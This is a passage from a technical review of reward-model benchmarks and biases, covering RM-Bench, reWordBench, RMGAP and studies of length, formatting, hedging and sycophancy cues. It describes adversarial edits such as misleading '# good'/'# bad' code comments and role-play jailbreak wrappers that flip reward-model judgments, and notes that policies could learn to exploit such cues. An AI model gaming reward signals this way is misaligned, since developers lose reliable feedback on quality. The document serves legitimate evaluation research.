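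A reward model with Hard accuracy near 50 per cent is not necessarily guessing, because guessing would also give about 50 per cent on Easy and Normal. Suppose each margin is the sum of a part due to content, which varies symmetrically around its average, and a fixed bonus for the more elaborate style. Hard accuracy is then 50 per cent when the bonus equals the average advantage of being correct. At 46 per cent, the bonus is slightly larger than that advantage.

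The overall average can't distinguish a style rule from guessing either. A rule that always picks the more elaborate response scores 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal, so its average is about 50%.

### RM-Bench scores, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average, but it scored 46.6 per cent on Hard pairs, and only 28.4 per cent on those in maths and 30.7 per cent on those in coding. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50 per cent on Hard pairs.

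Scores have risen a lot since then. The table below adds a later model reported in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) and the best model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Reward model | Results published | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 2024 | 88.4 | 66.5 | 33.1 | 62.7 |
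| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | 2026 | 91.7 | 87.3 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| Best Skywork-Reward-V2 model | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |

SOLAR, a chat model used here as an implicit reward model, had the highest Hard score of the 2024 top 20. But it scored 12 points lower on Easy than on Hard, so it seems to favour plainer responses. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three levels. A rule that always picks the plainer response would score 100 on Hard, so the Hard score is only informative next to the other two.

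The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 74.4, more than the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron did in 2024. *Skill-RM* (2026), which tests a judging system built on general-purpose language models, reports an average of 91.5 for its 27-billion-parameter version and 84.2 for a larger one. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) use the benchmark to test reward models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and Wang and colleagues use it to test a remedy for style bias.

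Averages from different papers may not be comparable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 72.1 for internlm2-20b-reward, which scored 68.3 in 2024. Weighting the four domains by their number of prompts, instead of equally, would raise the 2024 figure to 71.3, so the two papers may have averaged differently. There is also some reason to doubt the highest scores, because RM-Bench takes its prompts from public datasets and the leading Skywork-Reward-V2 model lost accuracy on JudgeBench when Zhilin Wang deleted an instruction about answer format. Still, the improvement isn't confined to one developer.

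The benchmark doesn't hold content perfectly constant. In the safety domain, the correct responses average 172 tokens in the detailed plain-text style and 25 in the concise one, and a response that short must leave something out. A reward model could therefore reasonably prefer the detailed version of a correct answer. Preferring a detailed wrong answer to a concise right one is harder to defend, so the Hard pairs are more informative than a simple comparison of styles. Length also varies within a style. In chat, incorrect detailed answers average 406 tokens and correct ones 351, so a reward model that favours length is at a disadvantage there even on Normal pairs.

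RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, so a high score doesn't rule out reliance on other cues. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for such reliance in five reward models, including a Skywork-Reward-V2 model that averages 92.8 on RM-Bench.

### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues took pairs from the first RewardBench and applied 28 transformations that should leave the correct ranking unchanged. Nine use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Ten imitate noise from real use, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. The other nine target code, maths or safety. The researchers tested seven trained reward models and three language models used as judges, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

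The table gives the accuracy of one trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, before and after eight of the transformations. The last column shows how many of the ten models fell below 50 per cent.

| Transformation | Before | After | Models below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% | 0 |
| Correct response placed above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% | 82% | 1 |
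| Prompt encoded by shifting each letter 13 places | 91% | 66% | 1 |
| Harmful request wrapped in a role-play "jailbreak" (one of four) | 91% | 87% | 3 |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | 95% | 73% | 0 |
| Comment "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% | 0 |
| "# bad" after lines of the correct program, "# good" after lines of the wrong one | 93% | 22% | 8 |
| Wrong program appended to the correct one, and the reverse | 93% | 15% | 7 |

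More ordinary changes also lowered the same model's accuracy. Paraphrasing the prompt and both responses cut it from 91 to 75 per cent. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which a human reader would not notice, cut it from 90 to 59 per cent.

Every correct maths response in RewardBench puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under a "# Answer" header, so a model can tell them apart by format alone. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the Skywork model's accuracy fell by 23 points, so part of its original accuracy probably came from the format. Another reward model, internlm2-20b-reward, went from 94 to 95 per cent, which suggests that it had not relied on this cue.

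The largest drops are harder to interpret. Appending the wrong program doesn't affect what the correct one does, because Python never reaches the code after the final return statement. But both responses then contain the same two programs in opposite orders, and telling them apart requires working out which lines run. The misleading comments don't change the code's behaviour either, though they make it less readable. When both programs carried the same comment, the Skywork model's accuracy did not change. Its scores therefore seem to depend on the words "good" and "bad", which is a serious weakness if a policy can learn to write such comments.

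Some meaningless edits raised accuracy. A reward model called QRM-Llama3.1-8B went from 70 to 91 per cent on the coding pairs when the researchers added "# bad" to every line of both programs. The edits also changed how the models ranked. The trained reward model with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Wu and colleagues did not guarantee that every paraphrase preserved the meaning, though the paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks. Some of the 16-point drop after paraphrasing could come from rewrites that blurred the difference between the two responses.

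### Comparing rewrites with rewrites

A language model told to change one thing usually changes others too. It corrects spelling and grammar and smooths the tone, and the reward model may respond to any of these changes.

Reber and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a feature that should not matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite every review, so that those starting with a vowel started with a consonant and vice versa. A reward model gave −7.6 to one review that began with "It" and was full of typos. It gave −5.6 to GPT-4o's version, which began with "Great" and had no typos. Comparing the two scores makes it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

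Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time so that it starts with a vowel again. This third version began "It was great", still had no typos, and scored −5.6. When the two rewrites are compared, both cleaned up by GPT-4o, the measured effect of the opening vowel on the score is zero.

The arithmetic is simple if the effects on the score add up. Let t be the effect of the feature and c the effect of everything else that the rewriter changes. For a response that has the feature,

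original − (feature removed) = t − c,

(feature removed, then restored) − (feature removed) = (t + c) − c = t.

For a response that starts without the feature, adding it and subtracting the original score from the new one gives t + c. The errors would cancel in a single-rewrite test with equal numbers of responses that start with and without the feature, provided c was the same for both groups. In the vowel experiment c differed because only one group had typos. If a test rewrites in only one direction, for example by adding bullets to plain responses, none of the error cancels.

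Reber and colleagues prove that their method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The incidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect instead of interacting with it. In the film-review experiment, the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of the original reviews moved further from zero.

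They ran a second check with a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model, since length should have little effect on whether a review counts as positive. As they made longer reviews in the sample more likely to be positive, the plain comparison showed a growing effect of length. The double-rewrite estimate did not change, while the single-rewrite estimate fell slightly but stayed near zero. On real reward models, plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than double rewriting.

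The first assumption seems doubtful for length. A language model has to add something to lengthen a response and remove something to shorten it, so the incidental changes may well differ by direction. Rewrite quality has no objective measure, and Reber and colleagues rely on reading samples. They also suggest comparing the scores of the originals with those of the twice-rewritten versions, which would match if the rewriter had changed only the chosen feature. The scores shifted noticeably when the researchers reversed the sentiment of responses from Anthropic's HH data and then reversed it again.

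This second round of rewriting is cheap. Producing both sets of rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

The same confound could affect RM-Bench, where the Markdown responses are originals, the plain-text ones were rewritten once and the concise ones twice. The effect is probably small, because GPT-4o wrote most of the originals and would find few typos to correct in its own text. The confound also can't explain poor results on Normal pairs, in which both responses have usually gone through the same steps.

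### When the prompt asks for a style

In RM-Bench and reWordBench, a reward model should ignore style, but it should take style into account when the user asks for one. *RMGAP*, whose two prompts about armed robbery were discussed earlier, tests this second case by keeping the responses fixed and changing the prompt.

The dataset has 1,097 sets of four responses. Seven language models wrote the responses to specifications on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels, and any two responses in a set differ by at least eight levels in total across the scales. Each set has four prompts with two paraphrases each, making 12 in all. The prompts usually describe a situation instead of naming the style.

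A reward model that ranks the responses in the same order for every prompt gets half of the comparisons right, as with the two armed robbery prompts. It puts the right response first for one prompt in four. A reward model that ignored style would do no better, because the responses in a set are meant to have the same content.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 models tested, ranks the right response first only 49.2 per cent of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, scores almost the same on both measures when asked to rank all four responses.

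The two models differ more in consistency, the share of cases in which all three phrasings of a prompt produce the same ranking of the four responses. It is 58.0 per cent for the Skywork model and 16.3 per cent for Qwen3-235B. Consistency is useful only together with accuracy, since a reward model that ignored the prompt would be 100 per cent consistent.

Results on RM-Bench and RMGAP don't always agree. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averages 92.8 on RM-Bench, and the version built on Qwen3-8B averages 82.6. On RMGAP, the Qwen version scores higher, with 70.0 per cent against 68.0 for the Llama version. That difference is small, but the Llama version's 10-point lead in resisting unwanted style did not carry over to recognising requested style.

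Some of the errors on *RMGAP* may be disagreements about the labels. A language model decided which response each prompt should favour, two others reviewed the result, and people inspected a random 20 per cent of the sets. A request for a talk that will hold teenagers' attention calls for a chatty explanation rather than a legal definition, but the choice between two less extreme responses may be closer to a matter of taste.

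## Which cues reward models have been found to follow

Older reward models tend to favour long answers, but some newer ones give correct answers lower scores for being long. Much of the newer evidence comes from *One Bias After Another*, which tested how length, hedging, agreement with the user, answer position and writing style each affect the scores of five reward models. One is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, an earlier kind of language model. The other four date from 2025. Three of these are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B, and the fourth is a Llama-based model that Malik and colleagues trained at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) while developing RewardBench 2.

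### Length

For the length test, the researchers had a small Llama model attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, 100 times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. They then had the same model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, and the rewrites averaged 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often at either length.

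| Reward model | Short correct solution beats wrong one | Long correct solution beats wrong one | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

At ordinary lengths, the DeBERTa model did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so its 83.7 per cent must come almost entirely from length. The four newer models all favoured shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* suggests that their developers overcorrected when they selected training data to remove the preference for long answers. Some of the penalty for length could also be fair, because a small language model may make a solution less clear when padding it out. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues recommend would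 have helped to separate the two explanations.

In the newer models, reward varies much less with ordinary differences in length. The same researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length within each set. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.30 for DeBERTa and between −0.02 and 0.03 for the others. On general requests, it was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the Skywork models, and −0.06 for the Ai2 model. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023, but they used different prompts and a different policy.

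On RM-Bench, by contrast, the Ai2 model tends to give higher rewards to more elaborate answers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 90.7 per cent when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 43.8 per cent when the wrong answer did. RM-Bench's elaborate answers contain Markdown and real detail, whereas the GSM8K rewrites mostly add words. The same reward model can therefore look biased for or against length, depending on what the extra text contains.

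Whether a reward model appears biased also depends on the test set. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) split RewardBench pairs by which response was longer. FsfairX, a 2024 reward model built on Llama 3 8B, got 95.1 per cent right when the preferred response was longer and 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. GRM, built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, got 89.9 and 89.3 per cent, so it appeared to have no length bias. Yet on RM-Bench, GRM's accuracy fell from 86.7 per cent on Easy pairs to 45.7 per cent on Hard ones. The 70-billion-parameter INF model showed the same pattern, with a gap of one point on RewardBench and 40 on RM-Bench. RewardBench pairs often differ a lot in quality, so a preference for style may rarely be strong enough to change their ranking.

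### Bold text, lists, emoji and exclamation marks

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested one formatting feature at a time. They collected 200 responses that contained the feature, made a version of each without it, and compared the two versions using seven preference models. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the version with the feature, counting ties as half, so 50 means no preference.

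| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic, trained as a judge | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise model, Llama 3 8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias, a retrained FsfairX | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
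| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr, an implicit reward model | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |

With 200 pairs, a model with no preference could score about 7 points above or below 50 per cent by chance. Six of the seven models clearly favoured bold text, but the models split on emoji. FsfairX rejected emoji 85 per cent of the time, while Skywork-Critic chose them 97 per cent of the time. The two language models that act as judges favoured every feature. The models that score one response at a time varied far more, so a developer can't assume that a reward model has the same preferences as a GPT-4 judge.

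These percentages measure how often a feature changes the choice between two otherwise identical responses. A reward model that added 0.01 to the score for bold text would score the bold version higher every time, although so small a bonus would almost never outweigh a difference in content. RM-Bench better shows whether formatting outweighs correctness, and for several models it does. Sun and colleagues report that the reward model from the Tulu 3 project scored 73.8 per cent when the two answers had the same style and 33.9 per cent when the wrong answer had a more elaborate style. Five other Llama-based reward models, including the Ai2 one, scored between 43.8 and 53.7 per cent on those harder pairs.

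The evidence on whether FsfairX favours exclamation marks is contradictory. In the edited pairs, it usually scored the version without them higher. But when Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench by exclamation marks, its accuracy was 90.8 per cent where the preferred response had more and 71.1 per cent where it had fewer, which suggests that it favours them. The edited pairs are better evidence because only the exclamation marks were meant to differ. In RewardBench, responses with more exclamation marks may also be longer, and FsfairX does seem to favour length there. The pairs where the preferred response had fewer may also be harder, since INF's accuracy fell too, from 97.9 to 90.7 per cent. The split for bold text is even less reliable. All three reward models scored either 66.67 or 100 per cent where the preferred response had less bold text, which suggests that there were only about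 three such pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how little training data it takes to create a formatting preference. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists 51 per cent of the time and bold text 57.5 per cent. They then added pairs in which the chosen response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these made up 0.14 per cent of the data (about 100 pairs at most), the model chose lists 71.5 per cent of the time. At 0.7 per cent, this rose to 77.5 per cent. The same share of bold-text pairs raised its choice of bold text to 88 per cent.

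Such pairs have an unusually strong effect because only formatting can explain their labels. In ordinary preference data, other differences between the responses could also explain the labels. The experiment is most relevant to developers who add synthetic pairs, since a small batch with one consistent formatting difference could have the same effect.

### Confident wording

*One Bias After Another* tested the effect of hedging by introducing the same answer with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four sets covering arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning. When the correct answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over an unhedged wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The paper's text gives this as 22.6 per cent, but its figures for each model are in points.

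| Reward model | Accuracy lost through hedging, in points | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 52% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 53% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 46% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 28% |

The last column is a plain average over the four question sets. DeBERTa lost the least, but only because it started near 50 per cent. Adding a few words of doubt to a correct answer made two of the Skywork models score it below a wrong one more than half the time.

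It is reasonable to prefer a direct answer when it is correct, but a wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged, since the hedge at least warns the reader. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 2.4 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that all five models prefer direct wrong answers, but its detailed results contain one exception. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, the Ai2 model preferred the hedged version 62.6 per cent of the time.

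The preference for confidence also depends little on whether the reward model can identify the right answer. On MMLU questions, the same Skywork model preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.7 per cent of the time when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and 98.6 per cent of the time when it had ranked them wrongly.

In a second test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the answers, recorded which label each reward model scored highest, and correlated that label with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first. The correlation was 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model, 0.27 for the Ai2 model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen-based models, and zero for DeBERTa. The better models therefore show some tendency to favor higher confidence when they rank the correct answer first, but the hedging test shows almost no sign of this.

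### Agreeing with the user and flattering them

Sycophancy can mean accepting a user's mistake or using a flattering tone, and reward models behave differently in the two cases. *One Bias After Another* tested the first by adding to each question a line in which the user suggested an answer. It used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion, so a model unaffected by the suggestion would always keep the correct answer.

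| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The Ai2 model is the clearest case of sycophancy. It almost never switched away from a correct answer that the user supported, but it did so for more than half of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one. DeBERTa does just as badly in the first column, but the cause must be different, because it also switched away from the correct answer 40 per cent of the time when the user had suggested that answer. Many of its original correct answers were probably luck, and adding any sentence to the prompt changed the ranking. Some of the smaller Skywork model's switches may have the same cause.

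Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery by having GPT-4o make a response more agreeable to a user who had expressed an opinion. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the four reward models chose it slightly less often. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as judges, chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern for affirmative tone, which the two judges chose at least 85 per cent of the time and no other model chose more than 60 per cent of the time.

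Politeness can still lower a reward model's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues added minor politeness markers to the rejected responses, the accuracy of an older Skywork model fell from 65.5 to 61.0 per cent. The flattery test measures average preference, whereas this one shows that a small addition can reverse some close rankings.

### Jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite responses to use more technical terms, or to touch on many aspects of a subject without explaining any. Across the five features they studied, the reward models disagreed on average with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs.

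The reward models chose the jargon-heavy version 47.5 per cent of the time, so they were close to indifferent. People chose it only 20.9 per cent of the time. If a reward model and the human majority made their choices independently at those rates, they would disagree on

0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 0.49,

or 49 per cent of pairs. The actual rate was a little over 50 per cent, so the reward models' choices about jargon contained essentially no information about which version people would prefer. Their fault was failing to share a human dislike, which is a different problem from seeking jargon out.

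The reward models wrongly favoured vague responses, choosing them over specific ones about 61 per cent of the time, while people chose them much less often. In one example, the question was how language researchers have studied clarifying questions. The specific response described dialogue systems and how researchers fine-tune models on ambiguous conversations. The vague one listed headings such as objectives, data, applications and challenges, with little under each. Most people preferred the specific response, but the reward models preferred the vague one. Long lists of headings are also a formatting feature, so the formatting may have influenced the models as well as the vagueness.

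The human labels vary in quality. The published agreement rate counts a unanimous vote by the three annotators as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so a rate of 77.3 per cent for jargon means that all three agreed on only about 32 per cent of pairs. All three agreed on about 57 per cent of pairs for vagueness, but the annotators for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what they were testing, so their labels are less independent than those of outside annotators would be.

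### Answer position and familiar styles

When a question lists several options, a reward model's score can depend on the position of the correct one. *One Bias After Another* moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. On arithmetic questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 points for DeBERTa, 17.2 for the smallest Skywork model, and between 7.6 and 10.8 for the other three. On MMLU, it was 2 points or less for all the Skywork models.

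When the question listed the options in a sentence instead, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the newer models favoured the first. The Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed between first and last position by 24.3 points on arithmetic, but by only 1.8 points on MMLU. Four of the five reward models also accepted the user's wrong suggestions most often on arithmetic. A number with no working is hard to check, which fits the earlier account that, in training, a cue counts for more when quality is harder to measure.

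The style test measured whether reward models favour text that a particular language model is likely to write. For each of 4,800 responses, the researchers calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this relative probability with the reward. Across ten language models, the average size of the correlation was 0.08 to 0.12. The largest single correlation was 0.37, between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

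All five reward models, including DeBERTa and the two built on Llama, gave higher scores to text typical of that Qwen model. They may all reward its style, or such text may often be better. The correlations also pool scores across prompts, although the zero point for each prompt's scores is arbitrary. They do not show that reward models consistently favour text typical of their own base model. For example, the smallest Skywork model was built from Qwen3-0.6B, but its scores correlated slightly negatively with how typical the text was of that base model.

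Malik and colleagues controlled for response quality by comparing reward models with each other, since a better response should rank higher with all of them. Reward models' slight preference for their own base models persisted when the comparison included only reward models trained on the same data. Training data also had an effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes responses from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork data did.

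### Newer models and human preferences

The newest reward models in these experiments, from 2025, penalize hedging, an effect as well established as any here. Acceptance of a user's mistakes also remains common, with large differences between models. The effect of formatting varies more. In the Ai2 model, style still outweighs correctness on many RM-Bench pairs, but it seldom does in the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model. These studies did not test the V2 models on emoji or exclamation marks. Length is the only cue whose effect has clearly reversed, and the reversal appears more in padded maths solutions than in ordinary responses.

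People share some of these preferences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models chose the version with more list formatting 89.5 per cent of the time, and people chose it about as often. The two disagreed on about 15 per cent of pairs, but two judges who each picked lists that often would disagree on only 19 per cent even if they chose independently. The low disagreement therefore mostly reflects a shared preference for lists, and is little evidence of whether reward models score a list lower when it is unsuitable.

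The evidence on whether people prefer longer responses seems to conflict. Zhang and colleagues analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to lengthen responses, people chose the longer version only 33.7 per cent of the time, while reward models chose it 60.1 per cent of the time. This is probably because longer answers on Chatbot Arena often contain more information, while the rewrites added words to answers that were already complete. People therefore seem to prefer the information that usually comes with length, while the reward models in that experiment had partly learned to reward length itself.

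The Arena votes are weaker evidence about small formatting features. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5 per cent of preferred responses and 15.8 per cent of rejected ones, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a human preference. But the preferred responses were also about 20 per cent longer, and longer text is more likely to contain an exclamation mark. Zhang and colleagues found no human preference for emoji or links, both of which GPT-4 favoured.

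There is no such comparison for hedging. *One Bias After Another* argued for which ranking was correct instead of asking people to judge the pairs, and users may well share the reward models' preference for a confident answer.

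## Whether accuracy predicts results in use

Preference accuracy can replace training a policy against every candidate reward model only if more accurate reward models lead to better responses. To test this, researchers measure the accuracy of several reward models, use each one for best-of-N sampling or RLHF, and correlate accuracy with the quality of the resulting responses. Published correlations range from below zero to 0.87, mainly because researchers chose different reward models, used them in different ways and judged the responses differently.

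### Choosing among sampled responses

The highest correlation between accuracy and results in use comes from best-of-16 sampling, in which a reward model picks one of 16 responses to each prompt. Malik and colleagues sampled the responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had not yet had any preference training, using prompts from seven tests of maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Across 113 reward models, a model's average on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the responses it picked. Of RewardBench 2's six domains, factuality was the best predictor, and maths was especially good at predicting results in maths and coding.

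They deliberately chose a weak policy because when they tried stronger ones, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, more of the 16 responses were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. Using a weak policy is reasonable for comparing reward models, but a developer whose policy is already good at the task should probably expect a weaker relationship than 0.87.

A correlation with test scores may not hold when the real target is human preference. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models as stand-ins for human preference. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B chat model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 combinations. A substitute's accuracy is how often it ranks RewardBench pairs the same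 way as the model serving as the truth.

To measure the outcome, they optimised one policy against the substitute and another against the truth, with identical settings, and scored both with the truth:

share of gain kept = (score with substitute − starting score) / (score with truth − starting score).

If the starting policy scores 1.0, the policy optimised against the true reward scores 3.0, and the policy optimised against the substitute scores 2.2, then optimising against the substitute achieves 60 per cent of the possible gain.

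Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. With both methods, substitutes with similar accuracy could give quite different results. Wen and colleagues also ranked the nine substitutes by outcome and averaged the reciprocal of the most accurate one's rank. This average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. A substitute that always came second would score 0.5, so the most accurate reward model was often not the best one.

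Random label flips are a mild kind of error. All ten reward models learned from the same responses and started from the same language model, so they probably shared any preference for length or formatting. If so, a policy that exploited that preference would have raised its "true" score as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about noisy labels than about superficial cues.

### Training a policy with PPO

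Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from the Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before further training. A version trained by direct preference optimisation on Tulu's preference data averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on Tulu's preference data, alone or with Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
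| Built on Tulu, low-scoring | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

For the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy made almost no difference to the PPO results. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6 on RewardBench 2. Very low accuracy did matter, and the worst reward model, which scored 6.1, made the policy much worse than it had been at the start. The levelling off may be partly because each figure is the best checkpoint from several runs, which leaves out any later deterioration.

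Of the 17 reward models, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling. With PPO, though, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with about 6 points for the nine in the first row. The mismatch between Tulu and Llama Instruct was fairly small, because both start from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not close the gap. The same three reward models also led on the first RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which controls for style, so those tests would not have revealed the problem either.

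The two reward models trained only on Skywork data started from the same model as the policy, but their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Their results fell between those of the other groups.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same line of models as the policy, and they recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. They base this advice on five mismatched reward models and one policy, and other results suggest it does not always hold.

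*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train four chat models against several existing reward models. Training against Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which is built on Llama 3.1, raised the average score over 20 tests by 1.9 points for a Llama 3.1 policy, 2.1 and 1.6 for two Qwen policies, and 1.4 for an InternLM policy. The Llama policy did not gain much more than the others, as it should have if the policy and reward model had to share an origin. The starting policies had already had more training than Tulu, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

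The same experiments include pairs of reward models that did about equally well on preference tests but not in PPO. The researchers first taught a reward model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, then trained it on human rankings. The versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted preferences similarly well, but after PPO, Llama 3.1 averaged 52.7 with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger. The Llama result is not typical, since the gap was 1.9 points for the larger Qwen policy and only about half a point for the other two.

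Dou and colleagues also trained versions without the recognition stage. These remained competitive on preference tests, but the InternLM policy's average after PPO was lower with them, at 59.5 instead of 62.6 for the smaller size and 60.8 instead of 63.2 for the larger.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of several sizes and similarly found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, even after correcting for style. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to earn higher rewards by writing longer responses. With the 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on ArenaHard and scored about 3 per cent higher on a maths competition. The choice of reward model barely affected coding. RewardBench accuracy does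 not reveal the smaller model's problem with length, but a developer could have spotted it by plotting response length during training.

### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that differ between users. It contains 2,830 pairs in which the chosen response follows what a particular user wants and the rejected one ignores it. Human raters rated both kinds of response highly for accuracy and relevance. The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 and PPO with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger language model judged whether the responses met the user's requirements.

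Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. The correlations for two earlier personalised test sets were between 0.03 and 0.14. With only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so these correlations are much weaker evidence that the benchmark predicts results in use than the paper claims.

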